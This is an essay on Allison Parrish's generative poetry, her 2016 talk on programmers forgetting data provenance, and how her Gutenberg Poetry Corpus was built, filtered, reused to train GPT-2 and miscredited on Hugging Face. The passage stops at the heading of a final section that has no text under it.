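# Allison Parrish on training data, corpora and consent in generative text

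## Allison Parrish's work and the 2016 talk on where data comes from

Allison Parrish is an American poet and computer programmer who writes programs that generate poems. She majored in linguistics and earned a master's degree in 2008 from New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program, where she now teaches artists and designers. Her faculty page, NYU's *Allison Parrish*, lists among her books *Articulations* (2018), her first full-length collection of computer-generated poetry. In CoRecursive's *Beautiful and Useless Coding*, a podcast interview, she said she tells her introductory class on the first day that programming is "beautiful and useless" and that students should want to do it for the reasons people take up oil painting or origami.

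Parrish first became widely known for @everyword, a Twitter bot. From 2007 to 2014 it posted an alphabetical list of about one hundred thousand English words, one every thirty minutes, and by the end it had more than a hundred thousand followers, according to e-flux's *Digging and Sinking and Drifting*, an essay on her poetry. She started it as a graduate student, half as a joke. People were calling Twitter useless, so she would tweet every word and thereby make every possible statement. When a word like "lunch" appeared in someone's feed between messages from friends, readers took it as a remark. The book version, *Everyword* (2015), prints each word with its posting time and its count of likes and retweets in place of a dictionary definition.

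### Where a text generator gets its words

Parrish traces the practice of generating text from existing words back to Tristan Tzara, the Dadaist poet who pulled words out of a hat a century ago. Tzara's recipe starts with a newspaper article that somebody else wrote. The poet cuts it up, shakes the pieces in a bag and copies down the words in the order they come out. A word that appears ten times in the article is ten times as likely to come out first as a word that appears once, so Parrish counts the recipe as a simple language model, a statistical model that predicts the next word of a text.

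A slightly better model chooses each word based on the one before it. Suppose the word "the" appears four times in a small collection of poems, three times before "sea" and once before "rain". A program that counts these pairs will follow "the" with "sea" about three times out of four, a pattern that comes entirely from the people who wrote those lines.

To programmers, a corpus is a body of text that someone has collected and formatted so that a program can work on it. If a program or model learns its patterns from that text, the corpus is its training data. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Like a simple program that counts which word follows which, it depends on earlier writing, but it uses far more than one preceding word and stores what it learns as billions of adjustable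 numbers instead of a table of counts.

In some text generators, the programmer supplies all the words. One is Tracery, a small programming language by Kate Compton that Parrish recommends to beginners. It works much like the party game Mad Libs. The user writes sentences with gaps and lists of words for the gaps, and the program fills them at random. Because the user wrote all the text, there is nobody else to ask for permission. The question of what a programmer owes other writers comes up when the program uses those writers' text.

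Old books are one source of other people's text. Most are in the public domain, which means that no copyright restricts their reuse, and Parrish later built a corpus of poetry from such books. The web is a far larger source. Programmers collect its text by scraping, which means using a program to copy text from websites in bulk, usually without asking the writers. The best-known collection of scraped pages is Common Crawl, which has archived the web since 2007 with little selection. *The triumph of the data raccoons* (2026) cites a 2024 Mozilla report which found that two thirds of the large language models developed between 2019 and 2023 used Common Crawl, and that it made up 80% of the tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads) in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3. Training data also includes printed books. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison drew attention to an investigation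 by the news site 404 Media that followed a shipment of rare books to an Amazon AI training facility.

Almost none of the people who wrote the scraped text wrote it for this purpose, and each contributed very little. *ChatGPT is awesome and scary* notes that large language models rely on blog posts, Wikipedia articles and even Reddit votes, so much of the internet-using public has probably contributed, yet most models would barely change if one person's data disappeared. The debt to these writers is hard to state because no single writer can claim that a model needed their work, even though it needed the writers as a group.

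Parrish's criticism of large language models dates mostly from the 2020s. But in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, she made an argument about programmers' habits in which she asked whose work lies behind a data set.

### "Programming is Forgetting"

On 7 October 2016 Parrish spoke at the Open Hardware Summit in Portland, a meeting of people who publish the designs of their devices so that others can copy and change them. Her title was "Programming is Forgetting: Toward a New Hacker Ethic". It was a pointed choice of audience, since her target was a creed that many open-hardware makers would recognize as their own. The journalist Steven Levy had set it down in *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984), a history of the enthusiasts, many of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who treated computing as the most important thing in the world. Levy drew six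 principles from their behavior:

- Nobody should limit access to computers.
- "All information should be free."
- Authority deserves mistrust, and decentralization deserves support.
- Hackers should judge one another by their hacking and ignore degrees, age, race and position.
- People can make art and beauty on a computer.
- Computers can change a person's life for the better.

*Literature Review 1* (2020), a blog post about the talk, reports that Parrish asked, "How could any of these things be bad?" She began her answer with a story from Levy's book. One night in the 1960s, a group of MIT hackers rewired a shared computer, the PDP-1, to give it an extra instruction. Afterwards, a weather program by Margaret Hamilton, who later led the team that wrote the flight software for the Apollo moon missions, stopped working on the machine. The hackers had followed the creed by taking a system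 apart and improving it without waiting for permission. Levy's first principle supports what they did, but it also counts against them, because they had deprived another programmer of a computer she needed. Parrish said that the book is full of such cases.

*Programming is Forgetting* (2020), a blog post that shares the talk's title, calls the Hamilton episode a bad example of the hacker ethic and argues that the principles deserve better interpretations than Levy's book gives them. The post has a point, since the hackers who broke Hamilton's program arguably broke their own rule about access, and a rule is no worse because some of its followers are hypocrites. But Parrish's complaint goes a little further than hypocrisy. "Access should be unlimited" doesn't help decide whose access counts when two people want the same machine in two different states. The hackers settled that question at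 night in their own favor, apparently without noticing that there was a question.

The second half of the talk moves from hackers to data. Parrish drew on linguistics and on general semantics, which is best known for the slogan that the map is not the territory. She interpreted Levy's principles as implying that a programmer with enough access could write a program that models the world perfectly. She argued instead that an abstraction always differs from the reality it came from. Before a program can work on something, someone has to turn it into data by choosing which features to record. The program has no access to the features left out, and this loss is the "forgetting" in the talk's title.

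The CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a data set from Carnegie Mellon University that Parrish uses all the time, illustrates this. This long file pairs English words with codes for their sounds. A program can use it to find that "here" and "there" do not rhyme, although they end in the same four letters. The file contains no recordings and leaves out pitch, pace and the grain of a particular voice. Its pronunciations are North American, so a poem in a Glasgow accent will rhyme in places where the dictionary has no rhyme. These limits don't make it a bad dictionary, and Parrish has built years of work on it. But its makers decided what a pronunciation is, and everyone who uses the file inherits that decision. In the CoRecursive interview, Parrish made the same point about data sets in general, saying that the way they cast the world results from "particular decisions that people have made". She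 has kept returning to the theme, including in a public lecture in February 2023, which Incite at Columbia University's *NLP for Social Science #1* announced under the title "Nothing survives transcription, nothing doesn't survive transcription".

*Literature Review 1* agrees with most of the talk but objects to how Parrish gets from Levy to the perfect model. According to the post, she relies on two phrases: that one learns about the world by taking things apart, and that imperfect systems infuriate hackers. But people often call things imperfect without believing that a perfect version could exist. The objection is fair, although the post's writer admits to not having read Levy's book, but it concerns only what Levy believed. The post agrees with Parrish that data always leaves something out.

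### Questions in place of principles

Parrish closed by rewriting four of the six principles as questions for programmers to ask themselves. She left the two about art and a better life unchanged. She replaced the principle of unlimited access with questions about who gets to use what programmers make and whom it leaves out. She replaced the principle of mistrusting authority with questions about what systems of authority their work puts into effect, what support they rely on, and whom they support in turn. The principle of judging hackers by their hacking became questions about what community a programmer assumes and invites.

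The longest replacement was for "All information should be free." It begins with "What data am I using?", followed by "whose labor produced it" and what "biases and assumptions" are built into it. Parrish also wanted programmers to ask why anyone chose to digitize or transcribe this phenomenon, and what the data leave out. These last two questions follow directly from the argument about forgetting. Asking about labor adds something new, because it means treating a text as somebody's work from the start. A person can accept that every data set is partial and still think of it as something they simply found. Earlier in the talk, Parrish had quoted the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin as saying that people who claim to discover something are often writing their own view over what was already there.

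Parrish asked programmers to account for the source of their data, but she stated no rule about permission. A programmer could answer every part of the question honestly (these are forum posts, strangers wrote them for free, nearly all of them are in English, and the short ones are missing) and then use the posts without asking the people who wrote them. The questions also don't require that the people who produced the data be able to refuse, be paid, or even be told. They do imply that a programmer should be able to say where the text came from and who made it, and that "it was on the internet" is a poor answer.

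Parrish's writing from the previous year suggests that the talk was not calling for a ban on reuse. In the introduction to *Everyword*, which e-flux quotes at length, she defended "writing with words appropriated from others" as a strategy of writers "whom language leaves behind". She included herself among them, as a trans woman for whom conventional language was not made. She cited the novelist Kathy Acker, who built books out of other people's prose and described the method as running into the language of others. This defense is incompatible with the view that nobody may use a text without its writer's consent. Parrish's concern in 2016 seems to have been whether people who take text know, and can say, what they took and from whom.

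By that standard, @everyword does rather badly. Parrish told CoRecursive that the bot worked through word lists she had happened to find, and that she no longer remembered where she found them. A list of single words is about as impersonal as text gets, and she began the project nine years before the talk. Still, somebody had compiled the lists and decided what counted as an English word, and the labor question can't be answered for her best-known work.

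### The case for keeping the principle

The talk found readers beyond the conference. *R03*, an assignment at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had students read or watch it by January 2019. Some readers thought Parrish had discarded something valuable. One published reply calls her questions good but argues that they cannot replace Levy's principles. It points out that when Levy's hackers said information should be free, a license for the Unix operating system could cost more than $20,000, and few people could afford even an editor or a compiler, the program that turns written code into something a machine can run. On this view, the principle was a demand on the institutions that kept people out, whereas Parrish's questions are all about "me": what I make, what data I use. A programmer could ask them every morning without changing a world where computing belongs to a few large companies.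 The reply also argues that questions express no belief, so they cannot replace a value like equal access.

The objection is partly wrong. Parrish's version keeps access, since in her first set of questions she asks programmers to consider whether what they make helps or hinders it. Her version does drop decentralization, an omission that will bother anyone who worries about a handful of firms owning the computers.

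Parrish bases her preference for questions on the argument that leads up to them. She uses the Hamilton story as evidence that people can follow a broad, attractive principle, do harm and feel justified, because they let the principle decide the matter before looking at the case. And if every program embodies somebody's point of view, the programmer has to find out whose, which no general rule can determine in advance. She warned the audience at the outset that her conclusions "might seem obvious" and said she hoped the path to them would be of value. That modest aim does not answer the critic's main point, that a programmer can ask the questions and ignore the answers without breaking any rule of hers.

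She and the critic, though, have different kinds of information in mind. Levy's hackers wanted manuals, tools and source code, much of it made by other hackers who were glad to share it or by companies that could absorb the loss. The principle that information should be free still seems right for a compiler, but it applies equally to a stranger's diary. A programmer who has to say whose labor produced the diary will at least notice that it has an author.

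## How the Gutenberg Poetry Corpus was built

Parrish made the Gutenberg Poetry Corpus in 2018. It is a file of about three million lines, each with the number of the book it came from. It grew out of a class exercise in which students typed the start of a phrase into a search box and used the autocomplete suggestions as material for a poem. Parrish wanted to run the exercise without Google, whose suggestions come largely from other people's searches, so she built her own stock of phrases from old books of poetry.

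### From volunteers to a clean archive

The books came from Project Gutenberg, a volunteer archive of free electronic books. Michael Hart founded it in 1971 by typing the US Declaration of Independence into a computer. Later volunteers typed whole books, or scanned them and corrected the scans against the printed page. By the time Parrish described her corpus in the paper *A Project Gutenberg Poetry Corpus*, the archive held over 54,000 texts, most of them literary works in English from the 1700s and 1800s.

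According to the header of Project Gutenberg's *The Song of Hiawatha*, which dates from the early 1990s, one book took a hundred hours to choose, enter, proofread and check for copyright. At that rate, the 1,191 books in Parrish's corpus would have taken about 119,000 hours, or 57 years of full-time work for one person. This estimate is very loose, because the hundred-hour figure comes from an appeal for donations that also values the project's output at a million dollars an hour, and because scanners have since replaced much of the typing. But even a tenth of the total would be years of unpaid labor. The volunteers gained no copyright from this work, because in the United States accurately copying an old poem does not create a new copyright.

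Parrish started from GutenTag, a 2015 project by Julian Brooke and colleagues that packaged Project Gutenberg for literary research. She did not collect the books from the archive herself. In *Gutenberg, dammit*, the documentation for the first of her two corpora, she describes that package as a 2010 DVD combined with newer books that she thinks someone gathered by web scraping. She puts a question mark after the remark because she wasn't sure how those books had been collected. Scraping an archive that exists to give books away is very different from scraping strangers' blogs.

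Parrish released Gutenberg, dammit in August 2018 and named it after Unicode, Dammit, a tool by the programmer Leonard Richardson. The collection contains the plain-text files in Project Gutenberg up to June 2016. Her program converted the files to one character encoding, left out any it could not decode, and sorted the rest into numbered folders. It also used code from GutenTag to remove the standard header and footer that Project Gutenberg adds to each book. A separate file lists each book's author, title, language, subject and copyright status. Parrish said she wanted to make it "really easy to do creative things" with the archive.

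Removing the headers can also remove the volunteers' credits. The header of another Gutenberg edition of *Hiawatha*, for example, has a credits line naming the people who prepared the text. The sample record in Parrish's documentation gives the author's birth and death years but has no field for a transcriber or proofreader. If a volunteer's name appears only in the header, it does not reach the corpus. The corpus does keep the book number, so a user can look up the credits in the archive.

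### Which lines count as poetry

To make the poetry corpus, Parrish selected the books whose subject field contains the word "poetry". A book of poems also contains prefaces, footnotes, page numbers and chapter titles, so her program then checked every line. It kept a line only if the line met these conditions:

- It has between 5 and 65 characters.
- It is not all in capitals, as many headings are.
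- It does not begin with a Roman numeral and a period, like the number of a canto.
- It does not come straight after a line of 65 characters or more, because a short line after a long one is probably the end of a prose paragraph.
- Less than 25% of it is punctuation, a count that includes digits.
- It does not begin with a square or angle bracket.
- It is not capitalized like a title, even if one counts only words of four or more letters.
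- It does not begin or end with a digit.
- It contains no word on a list of offensive words.

These conditions are a programmer's guesses about what a page of verse looks like, and none of them tests for rhyme or meter. Heflin (2020), in the MIT master's thesis *AI-generated literature and the vectorized Word*, counts "datafication", the stage at which writers turn text into data, as part of the authorial labor behind computer-generated books. The conditions support that view, since a different programmer would have ended up with different poems.

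Parrish's *Gutenberg Poetry Corpus* contains 3,085,117 lines from 1,191 books, according to its description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data sets and models. A programmer at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań downloaded Parrish's original file and got the same totals in a notebook called *Gutenberg poetry corpus*. The lines contain about 22 million words, an average of seven per line.

Not all of the lines in the corpus are poetry. The notebook prints ten lines at random, and two are in Latin, one is prose about Byron, and one looks like an index entry. Ten lines are far too few to estimate an error rate, but more cases are easy to find. Rows on Hugging Face show that book 48323 contributes critical prose about the Roman poet Catullus, mixed with quotations from his verse. The subject field is probably the cause, since "poetry" appears in the subject headings of books about poems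 as well as books of poems.

Others have also had trouble separating poetry from prose. The Princeton Prosody Archive's *Looking for Poetry Using Rule-Based Methods* (2025) describes a search for runs of lines that begin with capital letters. Many poems in the collection started with a quotation mark or a number, so the researcher allowed one exception per run, and prose still got through. The Princeton rule would have caught some of Parrish's mistakes, because wrapped prose often starts a line in lower case. But it would also exclude poets who don't capitalize every line, whom Parrish's conditions keep.

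Long lines are a bigger loss. A line of English iambic pentameter usually has around 40 characters, well within the limit, but older narrative poems often use longer meters. Henry Wadsworth Longfellow's *Evangeline* opens with "This is the forest primeval. The murmuring pines and the hemlocks," which has 66 characters, one over the limit. The second line has 69. The third has only 56, but because it follows a long line, the program would treat it as the end of a paragraph. Just two of the poem's first six lines would survive these rules. Walt Whitman's longest lines are several times over the limit. Transcribers have to break them to fit the page, and the program may then reject the first piece for its length and the next for following it. A model trained on the corpus would therefore see mostly Whitman's short lines.

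If Parrish had set the line-length limit higher, the corpus would have included more prose, because Project Gutenberg's transcribers usually wrap prose at around 70 characters. Preferring short lines that are probably verse makes sense for autocomplete, but it makes the corpus less suitable for studying the history of the poetic line.

To block slurs, a program needs a list of them, which anyone who opens the code can read. Parrish disguised the offensive-word list with a simple cipher, apparently so that people reading the code could see what the list was for without having to look at the words. The cipher doesn't keep the list secret, since the program has to decode it to use it.

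A word list does little to filter out contempt expressed in ordinary language. In the introduction to *The Song of Hiawatha*, Longfellow writes that "even savage bosoms" have longings and strivings for the good. The phrase contains no slur, so the filter would probably miss it.

### A line from *The Song of Hiawatha*

The Hugging Face description shows the format of the corpus with one sample row, which contains the line "And retreated, baffled, beaten," and the book number 19. This row is a good test of how well a book number helps a reader trace a line to its source.

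The line has 31 characters. Three are commas, a little under 10%, and only the first letter is a capital. The line before it has 38 characters, so nothing suggests the end of a prose paragraph, and the line passes.

Book 19 is Longfellow's *The Song of Hiawatha*, a long narrative poem published in 1855. The line comes from its second canto, "The Four Winds". The North Wind, Kabibonokka, finds a diver called Shingebis still fishing on the frozen moorland and tries to drive him out. Shingebis wrestles him all night, until the North Wind gives up and goes home. The row in the corpus includes none of this context, so a reader who sees only the line can't tell that it was the North Wind who retreated.

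Longfellow's poem draws on the legends of many Native American peoples, especially the Ojibwe of northern Michigan, Wisconsin and Minnesota, according to the introductory note to the Gutenberg text. Henry Rowe Schoolcraft, the superintendent of Indian affairs for Michigan from 1836 to 1841, collected the legends. The note credits his wife, Jane Johnston, and her Ojibwe mother, O-shau-gus-coday-way-qua, with researching, authenticating and compiling much of his material. It doesn't name the people who told the stories or mention whether they agreed to publication.

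The catalogue record for Longfellow's *The Song of Hiawatha* lists him as the only author. One of its subject headings is "Iroquois Indians -- Kings and rulers", because the historical Hiawatha was Iroquois, although most of the stories are Ojibwe. A user who followed the number to the catalogue and read only the record would attribute the stories to the wrong people. The correct information is in the book's note.

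By accident, part of the note is also in the corpus. It stands in the body of the file, not in the header, and its wrapped lines are mostly short enough to pass as verse. The first rows that Hugging Face displays, in what is supposed to be a corpus of poetry, are therefore a prose acknowledgment of where a poem came from. The acknowledgment has holes in it:

- The note gives Jane Johnston's Ojibwe name and translates it as "The Woman of the Sound Which the Stars Make Rushing Through the Sky". The translation is missing after its first word, probably because the rest has the capitals of a title. The next words are missing too, so the surviving rows run from "Schoolcraft married Jane" straight to "fur trader", which in the original describes her father.
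- The line with the dates on which Longfellow finished and published the poem is missing. Of its 61 characters, 16 are digits or punctuation, just over the limit.
- The signature, "Woodrow W. Morris", is missing, as is the date below it, April 1, 1991.

Morris, whom the catalogue now lists as the editor of Longfellow's *The Song of Hiawatha*, wrote that his father's family descended from the same Ojibwe chief as Jane Johnston, and that his mother used to rock him to sleep with passages from the poem. The corpus keeps most of that story but not his name. The rules for separating poetry from other text removed it, because they treat names and dates as signs of other text, even though people need them to trace a text. Removing the file's header did not cause the loss, since the header has no "Produced by" line and Morris had signed the text itself.

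The same rules removed lines from the poem. In the introduction, the narrator says he heard the stories from a singer called Nawadaha, and an imagined listener asks who Nawadaha was. The line with that question is missing, as is "Sang the Song of Hiawatha," a little further on. In the second canto, two lines about Wabun, the East Wind, and the woman he turned into the morning star are missing from the rows on Hugging Face. The longer words in all of these lines are capitalized, so the program would have treated the lines as titles.

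The corpus also contains a misprint found in the early Gutenberg file, "How he prayed and how be fasted", with "be" for "he". That file has "stem defiance" for "stern defiance" too, the kind of mistake a scanner makes. Project Gutenberg has since corrected both, but the corpus still has "be" because Parrish's source stopped in June 2016. The number 19 identifies the book but not the version, and a user who looks up the line today will find the corrected text.

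A line and a number are still far more than most training data offers. Parrish could have published the lines alone, and people who only wanted to generate poems might not have noticed. Because she kept the numbers, others could add to the record. *Project Gutenberg Poetry Metadata* (Ayres, 2022), a data set at the University of Cincinnati, supplies publication details for the books in her corpus.

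### Licenses and warnings

Parrish released the two corpora under different terms. Gutenberg, dammit has a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike license (CC BY-SA 4.0), which lets people copy and change a work if they credit its maker and release their own versions on the same terms. Parrish writes in its documentation that she chose this license in accordance with GutenTag's. The poetry corpus, according to its description on Hugging Face, was released under CC0, by which a maker gives up all rights in a work, so its users don't have to credit Parrish or anyone else.

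The two licenses may be compatible, even though the second corpus came from the first, because a license covers only what the licensor owns. Parrish and the GutenTag team could license their code and arrangement, but neither had any rights in a poem from 1855, and a file of such lines contains little else to own. Neither license requires users to name Longfellow, Morris or Jane Johnston. Crediting them is a matter of conscience, as is crediting Parrish for her own work under CC0.

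Brown University Library, which preserves both corpora, notes that Parrish made them to help other people create electronic writing rather than to show off her own. The generous terms suit that purpose, but she gives users two warnings in the documentation for the first corpus.

Some works in Project Gutenberg are not in the public domain, and Parrish tells users to check the copyright field for each work they plan to use. She believes that all the files may be redistributed, but says that it "might not be okay" to reuse the copyrighted ones.

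The second is broader. Parrish writes that a book's being in the public domain "doesn't mean you always have a right to use its ...". This line ends a paragraph about offensive material. In it, she explains that she made no systematic effort to exclude offensive documents, because they may have academic or historical value, and asks users to take care when they put such material into analyses or creative work. Out of context, the line sounds like the clearest principle about consent in her documentation, but she seems to have in mind the people the words could hurt, who are often not the people who wrote them.

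The paragraph only needed to say that some old books contain slurs, but Parrish wrote about having a right to words and denied that the law alone confers it. If that holds for a racist joke book, it is hard to see why it should not also hold for a story that an Ojibwe family told to a government official, though Parrish does not make that argument herself.

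## Poems and models made from the corpus

Parrish made poems from Project Gutenberg books for several years before she released the poetry corpus. In 2015 she started The Ephemerides, a bot on Twitter and Tumblr. Each post paired a raw image from a NASA space probe with a short computer-generated poem, whose words came from Sepharial's *Astrology* and R. M. Ballantyne's *The Ocean and Its Wonders*. According to e-flux, the bot ran until 2017, when changes to the interface it used for posting broke it.

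People found the poems sad. When Garcia asked in *Twitter Poems from Outer Space* how much of that feeling came from the code, Parrish replied that "a lot of that comes from the source text". She said the same program running on Charles Dickens and Dr. Seuss would produce very different poems. Because the poems have only two sources, anyone curious about what Sepharial and Ballantyne contributed can read them.

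Her other projects from those years drew on far more books. For *Our Arrival* (2015), the diary of an expedition through places that don't exist, she gathered about 5,700 sentences about natural things from Project Gutenberg and had a program shuffle their parts. For *The Average Novel* (2017), she downloaded every Gutenberg file labeled "fiction", turned the words into numbers that represent their meanings, and averaged them. The result is mostly the word "and", and readers can't identify any of the thousands of novelists whose work went into it.

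### How *Articulations* gets from one line to the next

Parrish's *Articulations* keeps its sources' lines whole. It came out in January 2018, seven months before *Gutenberg, dammit* was released, so Parrish must have taken the lines from an earlier extraction of the same archive. That extraction had over two million lines according to the publisher's page, over three million according to Heflin, and "several million" according to Parrish's short essay, also titled *Articulations*.

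The book's long first part, "Tongues", orders lines by sound. Parrish (2017) explains the method in *Poetic Sound Similarity Vectors Using Phonetic Features*. The program looks up every word of a line in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary and replaces each sound with a set of features that describe how the mouth makes it. B and P are both stops made with the lips, and differ only in that B is voiced. "Back" therefore comes out closer to "pack" than to "hack", whereas a comparison of whole sounds would rate them equally close.

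The program then pairs the features of each sound with those of the next. In "ring", the R has two features, the vowel four and the NG two. That gives eight pairs between the R and the vowel, eight between the vowel and the NG, and four more from markers for the start and end of the word, for a total of 20. The program also counts the pairs in reverse, so that "tack" and "cat" register as similar.

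Parrish found 949 different pairs across the whole dictionary and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to compress the counts to 50 numbers. Parrish chose 50 by trial and error, as a compromise between speed and accuracy. The program treats a line of verse as one very long word, so each line becomes a point in a 50-dimensional space, and lines that sound alike lie close together.

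The program starts the poem with a random line, then repeatedly adds the unused line nearest to the last one. A sample in the 2017 paper begins with "Sweet hour of prayer", the opening of a nineteenth-century hymn. It moves through hours of parting and meeting to "power avenging", and a few steps later it reaches purple flowers. Lines by a hymn writer and a nature poet appear close together because "hour", "power" and "flower" rhyme. Parrish writes that the procedure "flattens semantic, syntactic and stylistic differences".

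In the 2017 experiment, Parrish dropped every line that contained a word missing from the dictionary. If she did the same for the book, that could explain how three million lines became two million. In Longfellow's *The Song of Hiawatha*, this filter would keep "And retreated, baffled, beaten," which contains only ordinary English words, but would almost certainly drop a line that names Kabibonokka or Shingebis. Parrish lists the dependence on the dictionary among the method's limitations, as a technical problem, but it also means that the program loses many of the poem's Ojibwe names.

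### Poets without names

The introduction to *Articulations* credits Project Gutenberg, but the poems apparently don't identify the poets line by line. Rhizome's review *An Excess of Consciousness* imagines an annotated edition that would trace the fragments to their sources, and argues that it would defeat Parrish's purpose by returning them to their old contexts.

Parrish's essay includes an excerpt from a run of the program that she did not use for the book. One stretch ends with "O so white, O so soft, O so sweet is she!", the last line of Ben Jonson's "Her Triumph", but only readers who know the line could tell it apart from those around it. The excerpt also includes "Lento, -a= slow", which looks like an entry from the glossary of a language textbook, and "this Rule are noticed in footnotes", which is surely an editor's prose. The program uses editors' words as poetry and, as with the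 poets, doesn't credit them.

Rhizome is right that notes every few words would ruin "Tongues", which runs for 72 pages as a single block of prose, but a list of titles at the back would not. The later corpus draws on 1,191 books. At forty titles a page, listing them would take thirty pages, which is a lot for a book of about 125 pages but easy to fit on a website. Parrish does name her source when there is only one. The 2017 paper includes two rewritings of "The Road Not Taken", one with spikier sounds and one with rounder ones, and she names Robert Frost and prints the original poem beside them.

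Parrish firmly considers herself the author of *Articulations*. She told CoRecursive that it is "the book that I wrote", and said in a Motherboard interview quoted by Rhizome that Jackson Pollock doesn't attribute his work to "Jackson Pollock and Paintbrush". Rhizome disagrees, calling her the author of the program and the selector of the corpus but not the author or composer of the poem. Heflin is closer to Parrish's view, arguing in a thesis that literature generated with AI does not erase the author's role.

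The paintbrush comparison is a good answer to people who want to list the software as a co-author. It also implies that Parrish is responsible for whatever the program puts on the page, since a brush isn't responsible for a painting. But it doesn't account for Jonson's line, which would have to be the paint, because paint isn't already somebody's finished work. Parrish's description of the book in *Articulations and Compasses* is more candid about this. It calls the book's two parts "computational cut-ups of lines of poetry scraped in bulk from Project Gutenberg", and a cut-up openly takes other people's writing, as Tzara's did.

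The poet Jonathan Thirkield, writing in The Paris Review about the series that includes *Articulations*, says the human author of such work still makes two decisions: which source text to use and which process to apply to it. He is especially excited by another title in the series, Arwa Michelle Mboya's *Wash Day*, which combines transcripts of YouTube videos in which Black vloggers share their hair-care rituals. He calls *Wash Day* "multiauthored" and *Articulations* a "megacollage" of English poetry. Both books consist of other people's words, but Mboya's sources are recognizable as a group of people, so it is easier to think of them as authors.

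### Models trained on the lines

A cut-up leaves its pieces intact, so a patient reader can trace them with a search engine, but the lines of Parrish's later poems can't be traced this way. *Variational sestinoid spiral*, published in Strange Horizons, presents two poems from a neural network that she trained on a million lines of public-domain verse from Project Gutenberg. The network learns to compress each line into a short list of numbers and to rebuild a line from such a list. Given numbers that match no line in its training data, it produces a new one, sometimes with new words such as "muteous". One poem keeps starting lines with "A thing of" or "A thing is", which may owe something to the opening of Keats's *Endymion*, "A thing of beauty is a joy for ever", or equally to many lesser poets. Readers can't check which, because the network doesn't store its training lines with labels.

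Other people also trained models on Parrish's corpus. In February 2019 the writer Gwern Branwen used it to fine-tune OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. Branwen downloaded the corpus from Parrish's website and credited her in the tutorial *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*. The resulting text file is 117 megabytes and has exactly as many lines as her corpus.

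Branwen first ran a short command that kept the lines and discarded the book numbers. This made sense for training, because formatting wastes space and GPT-2 could take in only a small stretch of text at a time. It also removed the only link between a line and its book. Yet Branwen complained that the corpus lacked authors and titles, and trained a second version in which every line began with information about its book.

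In that second version, the label lets the model associate a style with a source, so the names that would let a reader credit a poet can also help a program imitate one. This is mostly harmless for poets long dead, but a living poet might reasonably want to be credited but not imitated.

Branwen found the results "sometimes even a pleasure to read". After a night of training, one sample described the sea as "a white-faced phantom" that floats motionless over the deep. Later, the same sample repeated variations on "With a love that never will" for dozens of lines. Anyone can search the corpus to check whether an earlier poet had already used the phantom image.

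No such search is possible for most of GPT-2's training data. OpenAI first trained the model on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, about 340 times as much text as Branwen added, and never released the collection. The model picked up line breaks and "thou" from the old verse, but it had already learned English from what people had written on the web. A poet who fine-tunes such a model on public-domain books to avoid scraped writing is therefore still relying on it. Parrish's own network was trained only on the million old lines.

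The public-domain part did not stay separate for long, either. In October 2019 Branwen and Shawn Presser retrained the model on a better-formatted Gutenberg collection combined with contemporary poems from the website of the Poetry Foundation, which publishes *Poetry* magazine. The technical change was small, just one more file in the training data, but many poets on that site are alive and their work is under copyright, so the age of the poems can't justify using it.

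### Milton's *Hiawatha*

Branwen knowingly removed the book numbers. Someone else's copy of the corpus on Hugging Face keeps them, gathers the lines into one row per book, and adds columns for author, title and the author's year of birth. The first row contains book 19, *The Song of Hiawatha*, starting with the note about Schoolcraft and the Ojibwe, but the added columns wrongly identify it as *Paradise Lost* by John Milton, born in 1608.

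The other rows in the preview are wrong as well:

| Book number | What the row contains | Whom the row credits |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | *The Song of Hiawatha* | John Milton, *Paradise Lost* |
| 20 | *Paradise Lost* | Aesop, *Aesop's Fables* |
| 58 | *Paradise Regained* | Friedrich Engels, *The Communist Manifesto* |
| 151 | *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner* | H. G. Wells, *The Island of Doctor Moreau* |

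The errors get larger as the book numbers rise. In Project Gutenberg, *Paradise Lost* is book 20, one after *Hiawatha* and one before the *Fables*. *The Communist Manifesto* is book 61, three after *Paradise Regained*, and *Doctor Moreau* is book 159, eight after the *Mariner*. Most likely, whoever added the names used each book number as a position in a list of all the books. Programs usually count positions from zero, so position 19 holds the twentieth book. The list probably also skips some numbers, and each skipped number pushes the later credits further off.

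This mistake is easy to make. It is also easy to notice when *The Communist Manifesto* is attached to *Paradise Regained*, but few people look at the rows before they train a model. Users who see that a name is missing at least know to look it up, but they may take a wrong name to be correct. The catalogue had already credited Longfellow and left out the Ojibwe families. The error moves the credit even further from them, to a poet who died 133 years before Longfellow was born.

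In July 2022 the University of Cincinnati's repository published the metadata file in which Ayres had collected publication details for the books in Parrish's corpus and added further fields from his own knowledge of the subject. This was slower than matching two lists by program, and it is the kind of labor Parrish had asked programmers to notice in 2016. The record gives the period as "Pre-1927", which was the cutoff for the public domain in the United States that year. Its description leaves the number of books unfilled, saying that the metadata covers "X hundreds of books".

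The repair is also a separate file, so people who download the corpus from Parrish, or the miscredited copy from Hugging Face, don't benefit from it unless they know it exists.

### What the maker still controls

Parrish had already given data away in 2014, when she released the word list behind @everyword. Many of the bots that imitated hers used it. One imitator put an obscenity before each word, and another used "lesbian" to modify words at random. By 2018 she had good reason to know that people would use a free data set in ways she hadn't planned.

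Parrish kept almost no legal control over the corpus. The copy on Hugging Face carries the CC0 terms she chose, so she cannot make its owner correct the names. She could take the file off her own website, but that would not affect the copies or the models. The Hugging Face description page is empty, so a user who starts there learns nothing about how she picked the lines.

The choices Parrish made before releasing the corpus affected the model Branwen trained on it. Branwen objected to her filter for offensive words, which had removed lines containing harmless words such as "Pakistan" and "homogenous", presumably because their spelling includes a slur. Branwen trained on the filtered text anyway. Branwen was glad that Parrish had kept the lines in their original order, because a model trained on shuffled lines could not have learned how one line follows another.

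Including the book numbers was the choice that mattered most for the original writers, but the numbers lasted less well because one command could delete them. The person who credited *Hiawatha* to Milton left them in, so anyone who spots the mistake can still look up the source, book 19.

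## Parrish's objections to models trained on scraped writing

By 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, Parrish had to explain how her poems differed from its output. Joanne McNeil's *Turning Poetry into Art*, a column in *Filmmaker Magazine*, quotes her saying she finds herself "having to be defensive" about the work. She said that she uses computation but isn't trying to make things that put poets out of a job.

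### The engine and the graveyard

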